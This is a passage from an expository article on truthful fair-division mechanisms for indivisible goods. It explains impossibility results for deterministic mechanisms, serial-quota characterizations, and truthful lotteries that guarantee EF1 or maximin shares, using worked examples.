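- Agent 2: [*m*ᵈ, 1, …, 1], where *d* is a large number

Agent 1 values the first good at *m*, more than the *m* − 1 that the others are worth to her together, so she strongly desires it and gets it. Agent 2 gets at most *m* − 1, which is 9 out of a total of 1,009 when there are ten goods and *d* = 3. If agent 2 had the first good and agent 1 had the rest, he would have over 99% of his total value and she would have 9 out of 19, or 47%. Only agent 1 would feel envy, by 1 point. Under the truthful mechanism, agent 2 envies agent 1 by at least 991 points.

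The comparison becomes arbitrarily bad as *d* grows, so no truthful mechanism can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best achievable proportionality or keep envy within any fixed multiple of the minimum. Earlier studies had shown only that truthful mechanisms can't always minimize envy. The argument requires that agents be able to report that one good outweighs all the others, so it does not apply when valuations are restricted, for example to 0 or 1 for each good.

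This example does not rule out EF1 or the MMS guarantee. Agent 2's envy disappears once we remove the first good from agent 1's bundle. His MMS is 9, because his best division puts the first good in one bundle and everything else, worth 9 points, in the other. He gets those 9 points if agent 1 takes only the first good.

Control of two goods is far more damaging. Suppose agent 1 controls the first two goods together and the valuations are these:

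- Agent 1: [*m*, *m*, 1, …, 1]
- Agent 2: [*m*ᵈ, *m*ᵈ, 1, …, 1]

Agent 1 gets both valuable goods, and agent 2 would still envy her if we removed one of them from her bundle. Agent 2's maximin share (MMS) is large because he could have divided the goods into two bundles with one valuable good in each. With ten goods and *d* = 3, his MMS is 1,004, but he gets goods worth at most 8 to him.

A truthful mechanism that is EF1, or that guarantees any fraction of the MMS, therefore can't let either agent control a pair of goods. Few picking-exchange mechanisms meet this condition, because an agent controls everything she starts with plus any one bundle on her menu. So if she has a menu, it can contain only single goods, and she can't start with anything. If she has no menu, she can start with at most one good. The agents can then trade only when there are just two goods and each starts with one.

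With three or more goods, only one simple type of mechanism remains. The allocator divides the goods into two groups in advance, one for each agent. Each agent takes her favourite good from her own group, and the other agent gets the rest of that group. One of the groups may be empty.

These mechanisms are ordinal because they use only each agent's favourite good in her group. Every known truthful mechanism with an MMS guarantee was ordinal, and researchers wondered whether one that also used the size of the values could do better. For two agents, it cannot. Menus of larger bundles depend on the size of the values, but they give an agent control of a pair of goods.

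### How much fairness is left for two agents

With up to three goods, every mechanism of this simple type is EF1. With four goods, such a mechanism is EF1 only if each group contains two, as when Ana chose between the piano and the painting and Ben between the clock and the rug. This split works because removing the clock, which Ben chose from his own group, leaves him with only the painting. Ana turned down the painting in favour of the piano, so she cannot then envy him.

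With five goods, EF1 is out of reach. Suppose agent 1's group contains a, b and c, agent 2's group contains d and e, and agent 1's values are these:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Agent 1 takes one good from her group, say a. If agent 2 prefers d to e, he takes d and leaves her e. She values her own bundle at 1.01 and his bundle of b, c and d at 2.5. Even without b, his bundle is worth 1.5 to her, so she still envies him and the allocation is not EF1.

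Splitting the goods differently doesn't help. If a group contains four or five goods that its owner values equally, she gets one of them and the other agent gets at least three. With more than five goods, one group always has at least three, and the same problem arises.

For the MMS, the best mechanism leaves one group empty. Agent 1 takes her favourite of all *m* goods and agent 2 gets everything else. Agent 2 always receives at least his MMS, because agent 1 takes only one good and so leaves at least one of the two bundles in his best division intact. Agent 1 has a much weaker guarantee. However she divides the goods into two bundles, one of them contains at most ⌊*m*/2⌋ goods (*m*/2 rounded down). None of these goods is worth more to her than her favourite, so the favourite is worth at least 1/⌊*m*/2⌋ of her MMS. If there are ten goods and she values them all equally, she gets exactly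 one fifth of her MMS.

No truthful mechanism can guarantee a larger fraction. Suppose neither group is empty and agent 1's group contains *g* goods. She values each of them at 1, one good in agent 2's group at *g*, and the rest at almost nothing. Her MMS is at least *g*, because she can put her own group in one bundle and the good she values at *g* in the other. If agent 2 takes that good, agent 1's bundle is worth only about 1. One of the two groups contains at least half the goods, so its owner may get no more than about 2/*m* of her MMS. The most uneven split, with all but one good in the same group, guarantees only 1/(*m* − 1).

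Two agents can always both receive their full MMS if the allocator knows their valuations, so with ten goods, requiring truthfulness can make one of them lose up to four fifths of hers. Before this result, researchers had shown only that no truthful deterministic mechanism could guarantee both agents more than half of their MMS.

Bu and Tao considered a weaker version of EF1, in which any envy must disappear after adding up to *u* goods to the envious agent's bundle and removing up to *v* from the envied one. They used the same characterization to show that, for any fixed *u* and *v*, no deterministic truthful mechanism for two agents can guarantee this once there are enough goods.

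The proof extends the argument about pairs. Suppose agent 1 controls *u* + *v* + 1 goods, and both agents value each of these at *m* and every other good at 1. Agent 1 gets all of the valuable goods. After agent 2 adds *u* of them to his bundle and removes *v* from hers, her bundle still has one more valuable good than his, and all his other goods together are worth less than *m*, so he still envies her. Neither agent can therefore control more than *u* + *v* goods. But then an agent whose menu covers a large group can take only a few goods from it, and the other agent gets the rest. If she values the goods in her group about equally and cares little for anything else, a few changes won't remove her envy. Bu and Tao's inequalities rule out the guarantee whenever there are more than 6(*u* + *v*) + 2 goods. With one addition and one removal, for example, it is impossible for 15 or more goods.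 They were mainly interested in lotteries, which can avoid this result.

### Three or more agents

The two-agent results don't immediately settle what happens with three agents, because they assume that every good goes to one agent or the other, and a third agent can take goods from both. The proof of the Control Lemma also fails. When agent 2 changes his report, truthfulness ensures that he does not gain a good from S, but agent 1 might now lose one to agent 3.

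In *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency*, Babaioff and Manaker Morag (2024) recovered a characterization for any number of agents by adding two conditions, non-bossiness and neutrality. A mechanism is non-bossy if no agent can change anyone else's bundle without also changing her own. With two agents and all goods allocated, this condition always holds, because each agent gets whatever the other does not. A mechanism is neutral if the names of the goods don't matter. For example, if every agent swapped her values for the clock and the rug, the two goods would change places in the allocation and nothing else would change.

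If no agent values two different bundles equally, a deterministic mechanism is truthful, non-bossy and neutral if and only if it is a serial-quota mechanism, in which agents choose in a fixed order and each takes a preset number of the remaining goods in a single turn. This theorem holds for additive valuations and many broader classes, and it allows the mechanism to leave goods unallocated.

Like random serial dictatorship, serial-quota mechanisms are truthful because each agent has only one turn. To see that the characterization needs all three conditions, consider what becomes possible without each of them:

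- Without truthfulness, a mechanism could give each agent in turn the goods she likes least.
- Without non-bossiness, it could let the first agent take her quota and then use her ranking to decide what everyone else gets.
- Without neutrality, it could hand out the same fixed bundles whatever the agents report.

The proof starts with lexicographic preferences, in which each good matters more to an agent than all the goods she ranks below it combined. For these preferences, the three conditions ensure that the allocation is Pareto-optimal. Suppose Ana receives x and Ben receives y, but both would be better off swapping. A truthful and non-bossy mechanism does not change its allocation when agents move the bundles they already receive up in their rankings. We can adjust the reports this way, without affecting the allocation, until Ana ranks y just above x and Ben ranks x just above y. If we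 now exchange the names of x and y in both reports, Ana must get y and Ben x, by neutrality. When we undo the exchange, each agent's new good moves up in that agent's ranking, so Ana keeps y and Ben keeps x. But these are the same reports for which Ana received x, which is a contradiction.

Babaioff and Manaker Morag then adapted a proof by John Hatfield to show that the mechanism must be serial-quota when preferences are lexicographic. They extended this result to other preferences with a new version of the Control Lemma. To cover mechanisms that leave goods unallocated, they added an imaginary agent who receives the leftovers. Her report doesn't affect what she gets, so she must come last in the order, and the real agents still face a serial-quota mechanism.

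These mechanisms are very unfair. Suppose five agents share 1,000 goods, and the fifth in line values only five of them, all about equally. Her MMS is the value of one of these goods. If the first four agents can take five or more goods in total, they might take those five and leave her with nothing. To guarantee her anything, the first four must take no more than four goods in total. Each of them also needs a quota of at least one, so each takes one good and the fifth agent may take the other 996.

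Suppose three goods are very valuable to the fourth agent and the other 997 are worth about 1 each. She could divide the goods into five bundles by putting one valuable good in each of three bundles and splitting the rest between the other two, so her MMS is about 498. If the first three agents take the valuable goods, she gets a single good worth about 1. In general, a truthful, non-bossy and neutral mechanism can guarantee at most 1/⌊(*m* − *n* + 2)/2⌋ of the MMS when *n* agents share *m* goods and *m* is at least *n* + 2. An allocator who knows the valuations can guarantee 7/9 of it.

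Leaving goods unallocated does not improve this fraction. It does make EF1 possible, but only if the mechanism hands out at most *n* + 1 goods. A serial-quota mechanism is EF1 only if every agent takes at most one good, except that the last may take two if everyone else takes one. The last agent's second good doesn't violate EF1, because everyone before her preferred the good they took to either of hers. With five agents and 1,000 goods, the mechanism would allocate at most six, whereas round-robin gives each agent 200 and is EF1 if the reports are honest. EF1 only compares agents' bundles with each other, so it doesn't penalize waste, and even a mechanism that gives nobody anything is EF1.

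### Adding Pareto optimality

Most earlier characterizations required the mechanism to be Pareto-optimal as well as truthful. Many serial-quota mechanisms are not. Babaioff and Manaker Morag give an example in which the first agent takes one good and the second gets the other two:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Second agent | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The first agent takes x, which is worth 11 to her, and the second gets y and z, which are worth 2 to him. If they swapped bundles, hers would be worth 20 to her and his would be worth 10 to him. The first agent would prefer this outcome but can't choose it, because her quota allows her only one good and she values x more than either y or z alone.

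Szilvia Pápai studied this problem in 2000. If agents always prefer more goods to fewer, such swaps can't benefit both sides, and the serial-quota mechanisms that allocate everything are Pareto-optimal. But if agents may prefer one excellent good to several poor ones, a truthful, non-bossy, neutral and Pareto-optimal mechanism must give every agent after the first a quota of at most one. With ten goods and four agents, the first agent then takes at least seven. This is unfair even if all the goods are nearly identical, and another agent who values only those seven gets nothing she wants. In 2001, Pápai published a study of mechanisms that need not be neutral. Bu and Tao report that these are dictatorships of much the same kind, except that the order in which agents choose may depend on their preferences.

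For two agents with additive valuations, Amanatidis and colleagues did not need to assume neutrality. They list three forms that a truthful and Pareto-optimal mechanism can take:

- One agent gets everything.
- One agent takes all the goods but one, and the other gets the good she leaves.
- One agent starts with a single good and the other with all the rest, and they swap everything if both gain.

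The possibilities therefore go slightly beyond dictatorship, though not every mechanism on the list is Pareto-optimal. Offering a full swap gives a Pareto-optimal result when there are two goods but may not when there are three. Suppose agent 1 starts with x and values x, y and z at 1, 5 and 1. Agent 2 starts with y and z and values the three goods at 3, 2 and 2. Agent 2 refuses the full swap, which would leave him with 3 instead of 4. Swapping only x and y would make both agents better off, since each would then have a bundle he values at 5.

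None of the three forms guarantees fairness when there are three or more goods, because each gives one agent control of at least two goods, which rules out EF1 and any guarantee based on the MMS. Dropping the requirement of Pareto optimality, and so tolerating some waste, raises the guaranteed fraction of the MMS only from zero to 1/498 in the example with five agents and 1,000 goods, at least among neutral and non-bossy mechanisms.

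### What remains unproved

Amanatidis and colleagues call how to characterize truthful mechanisms for any number of agents with additive valuations a fundamental open problem. They describe a large family of such mechanisms, in which each agent chooses from a menu over her own group of goods and the others share what she leaves. In one example with 100 goods and three agents, the second agent takes any six goods from a group of 30. The other 24 go to the first and third agents through a picking-exchange mechanism, which can depend on which goods she left. Trades can also involve all three agents at once. The family does not include every truthful and non-bossy mechanism.

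It is unclear whether any of these mechanisms is much fairer than a serial-quota mechanism. Babaioff and Manaker Morag leave open what happens for more than two agents without neutrality, and for neutral mechanisms that are bossy. Neutrality is a natural condition, because EF1 and the MMS don't depend on the names of the goods either. Non-bossiness is harder to defend as something an allocator should care about. It is very helpful in proofs, but the economist William Thomson has criticized it as a requirement in several models.

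Requiring neutrality can limit how many goods a truthful mechanism can allocate fairly between two agents. The mechanism in which Ana chooses between the piano and the painting and Ben between the clock and the rug is truthful and EF1, and it allocates all four goods. It is not neutral, because it treats the piano differently from the clock. A neutral truthful mechanism for two agents that is also non-bossy and EF1 can allocate at most three goods. When every good must be allocated between two agents, dropping neutrality raises the limit for EF1 from three goods to four but does not improve the best MMS guarantee. No comparable result shows how much dropping neutrality could help with three agents. Even for two agents, neither characterization covers non-neutral mechanisms that may leave some goods unallocated.

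## What can a truthful lottery guarantee?

A truthful lottery can be much fairer than the deterministic mechanisms of the previous section. One known mechanism is truthful in expectation and gives every agent at least a sixth of her MMS in every allocation it can produce, for any number of agents and goods. For two agents, the best possible fraction is two thirds.

### Probabilities first, allocations second

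Suppose Carla and David share two equally good paintings, and each should have a 50% chance of getting each one. If the allocator tosses a separate coin for each painting, then half the time one person gets both. If the allocator tosses a single coin to decide who gets which painting, each person always gets one. Both lotteries give each person the same chance of getting each painting, but only the second is fair ex post.

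Bu and Tao use this freedom to build mechanisms in two steps, and later work follows the same plan. The first step turns the agents' reports into probabilities, where *p*ᵢ(*g*) is the probability that agent *i* receives good *g*. The second step finds a lottery over fair allocations that reproduces these probabilities.

Incentives depend on the first step alone. With additive valuations, agent *i*'s expected value is

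Σ *p*ᵢ(*g*) · *v*ᵢ(*g*),

where the sum runs over all goods. Two lotteries with the same probabilities are therefore worth the same to an agent who cares only about her expected value. If no misreport can raise this sum, the mechanism is truthful in expectation, and the second step may use the reported values in any way that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

This works only if valuations are additive. Suppose two people are dividing a left glove and a right glove, each worthless without the other. If a coin toss decides who gets the pair, each person receives half its value in expectation. If the lottery instead always gives them one glove each, both receive nothing of value, even though each person still has a 50% chance of getting either glove.

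The hard part is to find probabilities that give agents no reason to misreport their valuations and that a lottery over fair allocations can reproduce. For example, if the first step gave one agent every good with certainty, no lottery could make the result fair.

### Equal division as a lottery

The simplest truthful rule gives each of the *n* agents a 1/*n* chance of each good, whatever they report. Giving everything to one agent chosen at random produces these probabilities, but the allocator can use the reports to find a fairer lottery with the same probabilities.

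For two agents, Bu and Tao divide the goods into two bundles such that the allocation is EF1 whichever agent gets which bundle, then toss a coin to assign them. One way to find the bundles is to rank all the goods from best to worst for each agent and pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, adding a worthless good if the number is odd. The allocator then puts the two goods in each pair, on both lists, into different bundles. This is always possible because following the pairs from good to good, alternating between the two lists, leads back to the starting good after an even number of steps, so the allocator can put the goods along the way into the two bundles alternately.

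Each agent gets one good from each of her pairs, whichever bundle she receives. Suppose we remove from the other agent's bundle the good that belongs to her first pair. She then values each good left in his bundle no more than the good she holds from the pair before it, so the allocation is EF1.

In Ana and Ben's inheritance, this method can produce the bundles {piano, rug} and {painting, clock}. Half the time Ana gets the first bundle, worth 68 points to her, and Ben gets the second, worth 60 to him. Otherwise they get the opposite bundles, worth 32 to Ana and 40 to Ben, as in Allocation C from the first section. Each expects 50 points, so on average they gain nothing from their different tastes.

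### Three agents and four goods

With three agents, equal division can rule out EF1 altogether. Bu and Tao give an example with four goods:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Farid | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Grace | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose every allocation in the lottery were EF1. Each agent would then always get at least one of her three favourite goods. If she got none, her bundle would be worth at most 1 to her, while one of the other agents would hold at least two of her favourites, each worth at least 2 to her. Under equal division, she receives 3 × 1/3 = 1 of her favourites in expectation. Since she never gets fewer than one, she must get exactly one every time.

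A third of the time, Grace gets a, which is one of her three favourites, so she gets neither c nor d. She can't get b either, because she would then hold two goods worth 4 each to Eva, who could have at most c and d, worth 3 together. So b goes to Eva or Farid. If Eva gets b, she has one of her three favourites and can't also get c, so c goes to Farid. Farid also needs one of his own three favourites, a, b and d, and only d is left. He ends up with c and d, worth 4 each to Grace, whose own bundle is worth 2 to her, so the allocation is not EF1. If Farid gets b instead, Eva ends up with c and d, and the allocation again fails EF1.

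Bu and Tao's mechanism for three agents therefore departs from equal division. It sorts the goods into groups of three by the third agent's ranking, with her three favourites in the first group, and gives her a one-third chance of every good, so she has no reason to lie. The first two agents also start with a one-third chance of every good. Within each group, if their favourites differ, each trades her chance of the other's favourite for the other's chance of her own. An agent's report only determines which good she receives in this swap, and no swap takes place if she names the other agent's favourite, so she does best by naming her true favourite. Ties need special treatment, because breaking them by a fixed order would reward some lies.

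With these probabilities, Bu and Tao can ensure that any envy disappears once one good is added to the envious agent's bundle and one is removed from the envied bundle. They cannot ensure EF1, because the four-good example is a counterexample for this rule too.

For *n* agents, the lottery again starts from equal division. If the allocator may cut up to *n*(*n* − 1) goods into pieces, he can form *n* bundles that each agent considers equal in value. He then puts the cut goods back together, adds at most *n* − 1 of them to each bundle, and assigns the bundles at random. Any envy disappears after adding up to (*n* − 1)² goods to the envious agent's bundle and removing up to *n* − 1 from the envied one. With five agents, this means adding up to 16 goods and removing up to 4. That is a weak guarantee for 30 goods but a reasonable one for 10,000. Unlike with deterministic mechanisms, these numbers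 don't grow with the number of goods.

### Equal division and the maximin share

Bu and Tao also showed that equal division can guarantee every agent 1/*n* of her MMS. They split each agent's ranking into groups of *n* goods, and their lottery always gives her exactly one good from each of her groups. However she divides the goods into *n* bundles, at least one bundle contains none of her top *n* − 1 goods, so her MMS is at most the total value of all the other goods. Her good from each group is worth at least as much to her as the last good in that group and any good in the next one. Summed over all the groups, her goods are therefore worth at least 1/*n* of that total. The same lottery brings each agent within one good of her proportional share.

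No other lottery with equal probabilities can guarantee a larger fraction of the MMS. Babaioff and colleagues prove this with an example. For five agents, it has four large goods and five small ones. The first agent values each large good at 5 and each small one at 1, so her MMS is 5. The other four want only the small goods, which they value equally. Under equal division, the first agent receives 4/5 of a large good on average, so in some draws she gets none. In such a draw, each of the other four needs a small good to get anything of value. That leaves the first agent with at most one small good, worth a fifth of her MMS.

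### The cyclic unit-quota rule

In this example, four agents have a chance of getting large goods they don't want. To favour those who do want them, Babaioff and colleagues start from a serial-quota mechanism. The agents sit in a circle. Starting with one agent, each takes a single good in turn, and the last also gets everything left over. The mechanism is truthful for any given starting agent, so it remains truthful if the allocator picks that agent at random.

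Babaioff and colleagues call this procedure the cyclic unit-quota rule. Each draw is very unfair, as with other serial-quota mechanisms. But incentives depend only on the probabilities, so the researchers replace the lottery with a fairer one that has the same probabilities.

In the new lottery, each agent keeps the good she picked and the agents share the leftovers. Suppose there are five agents and it is the second agent's turn to pick. Only one good has been taken, and it came from at most one bundle in her best division, so the remaining goods are worth at least four times her MMS. Her pick plus a quarter of every leftover good would therefore give her at least her MMS. By the same reasoning, the five agents in order would need 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and all of each leftover good. These fractions add up to 2.28, so the mechanism has to scale them down.

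In general, they add up to the harmonic number *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which grows roughly like the natural logarithm of *n*. Restoring the right probabilities and converting fractions into whole goods lowers the guarantee a little further. The final guarantee is 1/(*H*ₙ₋₁ + 2) of the MMS, or about 24% for five agents and 14% for a hundred, compared with 20% and 1% under equal division.

The mechanism needs only a ranking from each agent, and no method that uses rankings alone can do much better. As Babaioff and colleagues note, Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis showed in 2016 that such a method cannot guarantee more than 1/*H*ₙ of the MMS, even if everyone is honest. Suppose all *n* agents submit the same ranking of a very large number *m* of goods. If we number the agents in order of the best good each receives, agent *i* gets none of the top *i* − 1 goods. The allocator cannot rule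 out that she values those goods at 1 each and all the others equally, at *n* − *i* + 1 in total. Her MMS would then be about 1, and to give her a fraction *α* of it, he must give her about *αm*/(*n* − *i* + 1) goods. He has to allow for this possibility with every agent, which takes about *αmH*ₙ goods. He has only *m*, so *α* can be at most about 1/*H*ₙ.

A constant guarantee therefore requires some information about the size of the values, but Babaioff and colleagues found that very little is enough. A mechanism can guarantee each agent a quarter of her MMS if it also knows how many of her top *n* goods are worth less than that. This number affects the order in which agents choose, so if it is private, they may gain by misreporting it. A version that mostly uses a random order guarantees a fraction of the MMS on the order of 1/log log *n* and limits the proportional gain from lying to an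 amount that shrinks faster than any inverse power of *n*. Babaioff and colleagues conjectured that a fully truthful mechanism could guarantee a constant fraction.

For two agents, they reached two thirds of the TPS with exact truthfulness. If the agents' favourites differ, each gets her favourite for certain and has a 50% chance of each remaining good. If they share a favourite, each reports whether it is worth at least two thirds of her share. If both say yes, a coin toss decides who gets it, and the other agent gets all the rest. Otherwise the mechanism forms two more balanced bundles and assigns them by coin toss. The answers can't change either agent's expected value, because each has a 50% chance of every good whatever they report. The earlier example of two agents and three identical goods shows that no allocator can guarantee a larger fraction of the TPS, even if he knows the valuations.

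### The top-set competitive rule

Ma and colleagues proved the conjecture with a different rule. Each agent nominates the *n* − 1 goods she values most, which form her top set *T*ᵢ. Her probability of receiving good *g* is

*p*ᵢ(*g*) = 1/*n* + *t*ᵢ(*g*)/*n* − *c*ᵢ(*g*)/(*n*(*n* − 1)),

where *t*ᵢ(*g*) is 1 if she nominates *g* and 0 if she doesn't, and *c*ᵢ(*g*) is the number of other agents who nominate it. Each nomination raises one agent's chance of a good by 1/*n* and lowers the others' chances by the same amount in total, so the probabilities for each good always add up to 1.

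The proof of truthfulness is short. Summing over the goods, with *M* as the set of all goods, gives agent *i* an expected value of

*v*ᵢ(*M*)/*n* + *v*ᵢ(*T*ᵢ)/*n* − Σ *v*ᵢ(*T*ⱼ)/(*n*(*n* − 1)),

where the last sum runs over the other agents *j*. Her report affects only the second term. That term is largest when she nominates the *n* − 1 goods that are really worth most to her, so she cannot gain by lying.

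To see the rule at work, return to Eva, Farid and Grace, and lower Eva's value for b so that she values a, b, c and d at 4, 3, 2 and 1. Eva and Farid nominate a and b, while Grace nominates c and d. The probabilities are:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Farid | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Grace | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Eva's expected value is 2 + 1.5 + 0.33 + 0.17 = 4, compared with 3.33 under equal division. If she nominated a and c instead, her chance of b would fall to 1/6 and her chance of c would rise to 1/2. She would lose 1 in expected value from b and gain only 0.67 from c, so her total would drop to 3.67.

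The rule is also envy-free ex ante. Two agents have different chances of getting a good only if exactly one of them nominates it, and that agent's chance is then higher by 1/(*n* − 1). Eva therefore prefers her own chances to Grace's, which are worth only 2 to her.

A separate draw for each good would leave Eva with nothing 17% of the time. A better lottery tosses a coin to decide which of a and b goes to Eva and which goes to Farid. Grace gets both c and d a third of the time, only c a third of the time, and only d a third of the time. When she misses one, another coin toss decides whether Eva or Farid gets it. The probabilities match the table, and every agent always receives at least her MMS, which is 3 for each agent.

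The rule also does better in the example that limited equal division to a fifth of the MMS. The agent who values the four large goods nominates all of them, and nobody else does, so her chance of each rises from 1/5 to 2/5. Because the four chances add up to 1.6, a lottery can give her at least one large good every time.

### Building the lottery

A lottery can have the right probabilities and still produce an unfair allocation. Suppose ten agents have identical valuations, with nine large goods worth 1 each and many small goods worth 1 in total. Everyone's MMS is about 1. All ten nominate the nine large goods, so each has a 1/10 chance of every good. A standard method that gives every agent one good from each group of ten would leave the agent who gets no large good with only a tenth of the small ones. The allocator can instead randomly give one agent all the small goods and each of the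 others one large good. This keeps the same probabilities and gives everyone her MMS.

Ma and colleagues apply this idea to arbitrary valuations. They call a good high for an agent if it is worth at least a sixth of her TPS, so one high good is enough to meet the guarantee. The lottery has four steps:

1. It reserves at most one high good for each agent at random, without exceeding her probability for any good.
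2. If an agent's chances of high goods add up to less than 1, she sometimes gets none. She then receives a fraction 1/*k* of each of her other goods, except those reserved for someone else and the most popular ones. The number *k* is at least 2 and is larger for agents who are more likely to miss out.
3. It rounds these fractions to whole goods, which costs her less than the value of one such good.
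4. It assigns the remaining goods at random so that each agent's total chance of each good is exactly what the rule requires.

The first step needs two further restrictions. If several agents who depended on the same small goods all missed out at once, they might have to split goods that are only enough for one of them, so the lottery spreads such agents across different draws. It also limits how many less popular goods it reserves, because otherwise it might give away everything that an unlucky agent still values. These restrictions have a nested structure, so a classical theorem guarantees that some lottery over whole allocations satisfies all of them and has the right probabilities.

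If all her lower-valued goods were available, an agent who missed out would receive fractions worth at least half her TPS. Rounding can reduce this by up to a sixth of her TPS, and the missing goods account for the rest of the loss, leaving her at least a sixth. This calculation excludes anything she receives in the fourth step, so the mechanism may do better than this bound. In an example where the first three steps leave an agent with barely more than a sixth, one good from the fourth step could bring her to about a third.

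Ma and colleagues developed the proof with the help of AI models. OpenAI's models drafted a version that guaranteed 1/7, the researchers reworked it to get 2/13, and GPT-6 Pro then raised the guarantee to 1/6.

### How much truthfulness costs

An allocator who knows the valuations can guarantee a fraction of the MMS that approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. Truthful lotteries can't match this. *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation* (Babaioff and Frosh, 2026) proves that no mechanism that is truthful in expectation can guarantee more than 2/3 of the MMS for two agents, 6/7 for three, or 9/10 for any larger number. The two-agent mechanism described above is therefore the best possible for the MMS as well as the TPS.

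Their proof of the 9/10 limit uses a single lie. With three agents, it requires eight goods:

| | a₁, a₂ | b₁, b₂, b₃ | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 each | 3 each | 5.9 | 6 | 7 |
| Misreport | 1 each | 3 each | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Suppose all three agents have the true values in the table and a mechanism guarantees each of them more than 10/11 of their MMS. Their MMS is 9.9, because they can divide the goods into bundles worth 9.9, 10 and 10. An agent who reports these values must therefore get more than 9, which with these goods means at least 9.9. The eight goods are worth 29.9 in total, so if everyone is honest, at least one agent's expected value is at most 9.97.

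If this agent submits the misreport, her MMS according to the report is 9, so the mechanism must give her a bundle worth at least 9 by her report. Every such bundle is truly worth at least 10 to her, except {a₁, a₂, e} and {b₁, b₂, b₃}, which are worth 9. But if she got either of these, the other two agents could not both get 9.9 from what was left. For example, if she got the three b's, the other two would share goods worth 1, 1, 5.9, 6 and 7. One of them would get at most one of the three large goods, and therefore at most 9 in total. The mechanism must therefore give her a bundle truly worth at least 10, so she gains by misreporting.

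Moving c closer to 6 lowers the limit from 10/11 towards 9/10, and adding one valuable good for each additional agent extends the proof to larger groups. With so few goods, there is always an allocation that gives everyone her full MMS, so the loss comes from incentives alone. The limit holds even if all agents share a ranking that the allocator already knows. Allowing agents a small gain from lying doesn't remove the limit either, because beating 9/10 by a fixed amount requires allowing gains of at least order 1/*n*. The proof does not cover Bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms.

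The following table shows the fraction of the MMS that each approach provably guarantees, along with the upper limit:

| Agents | Bu and Tao | Babaioff and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 17% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 29% | 17% | 86% |
| 10 | 10% | 21% | 17% | 90% |
| 100 | 1% | 14% | 17% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 11% | 17% | 90% |

The constant of 1/6 becomes the best guarantee only from 32 agents onwards. For a typical inheritance, the older mechanisms guarantee more.

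### Risk and regret

Truthfulness in expectation is enough only for risk-neutral agents, who care only about their expected value. Suppose Carla and David both value a camera at 35, a guitar at 33 and two lamps at 16 each, and they use the two-agent mechanism of Babaioff and colleagues. If both are honest, the camera is their shared favourite, and a coin toss decides who gets it, worth 35, and who gets everything else, worth 65, so Carla's expected value is 50.

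If Carla falsely ranks the guitar first, she gets it for certain, David gets the camera, and they take one lamp each. Her bundle is then always worth 49. Lying lowers her average by one point but removes all the risk, so a cautious person could reasonably prefer it. If she is honest and loses the toss, she gets 35 and may regret not having lied.

A universally truthful mechanism would rule out such regret, but it would be as unfair ex post as deterministic truthful mechanisms. Risk neutrality is a standard assumption in mechanism design, but it is more plausible for a company that allocates machine time every week than for siblings who divide their parents' belongings once.

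Agents also have to trust the draw, and someone who sees only the final allocation can't check that she had the chances she was promised. For most of these mechanisms, the whole lottery can be published in advance. With *n* agents and *m* goods, it is a list of at most *m*(*n* − 1) + 1 allocations and their probabilities, so five agents and ten goods need at most 41 allocations. Babaioff and colleagues point out that the agents can then verify their chances and even run the draw themselves.

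### What remains open

Nobody knows whether a truthful lottery can guarantee EF1 for three or more agents. Bu and Tao note that the other truthful rules they considered keep every agent's chance of every good between 0 and 2/*n*, and that this may be too close to equal division. The top-set competitive rule has the same range, but it passes the test that equal division failed. With the original values for Eva, Farid and Grace, the lottery described above is EF1 in every draw. One example does not settle the general case, and Ma and colleagues designed their lottery to guarantee shares rather than limit envy.

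For the MMS, the best constant is between 1/6 and 9/10 for large numbers of agents, and between 1/3 and 6/7 for three agents. The gap is narrower for the TPS, because even an allocator who knows the valuations can guarantee only *n*/(2*n* − 1) of it, which is just over half when *n* is large. Ma and colleagues suggest that a sharper analysis or a better choice of *k* might improve on 1/6, but that a much larger constant may require a new rule for the probabilities or a new way of turning them into allocations.

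Bu and Tao can combine truthfulness and EF1 with efficiency (Pareto optimality) when each good has one of two possible values, but not in general when there are three possible values. These are worst-case results. *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* (2026) examines whether truthfulness, fairness and efficiency are compatible in most cases when valuations are random.

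## For which valuations are fairness, efficiency and truthfulness compatible?

A mechanism can be truthful, EF1 and Pareto-optimal if each agent wants some of the goods and has no use for the others. Several richer kinds of valuation also allow this combination. But if additive valuations can assign a good three different values, no mechanism can have all of these properties, even if there are only two agents and the mechanism can randomize.

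### Goods that agents either want or don't

With binary additive valuations, each good is worth 0 or 1 to each agent, so a bundle is worth the number of goods in it that the agent wants. An allocation is Pareto-optimal if every good that somebody wants goes to someone who wants it.

In *Fair Division with Binary Valuations*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues showed that maximizing Nash welfare, the product of the agents' values, is truthful for these valuations if the rule leaves goods that nobody wants unallocated and breaks ties by a fixed order of the agents, maximizing the first agent's value, then the second's, and so on. Babaioff and colleagues independently found the same mechanism in *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations*. They call it the prioritized egalitarian mechanism, because with these valuations the product is largest when the agents' values are as equal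 as possible.

Suppose Carla comes first in the order, and she and David want these goods:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| David | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Carla gets a, b and one of the two contested goods, c and d. David gets e and the other contested good, so Carla has three goods and David two. The product would be the same if Carla had two and David three, but the tie is broken in Carla's favor.

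David might hide that he wants e, so that he seems to need both c and d. The rule would then give him both but leave e unallocated, so he would still have two goods. If he instead claimed to want f, he would get e, f and one contested good, but f is worthless to him. If he claimed to want a, he would get e and one of a, c and d, which is again no more than two goods he wants.

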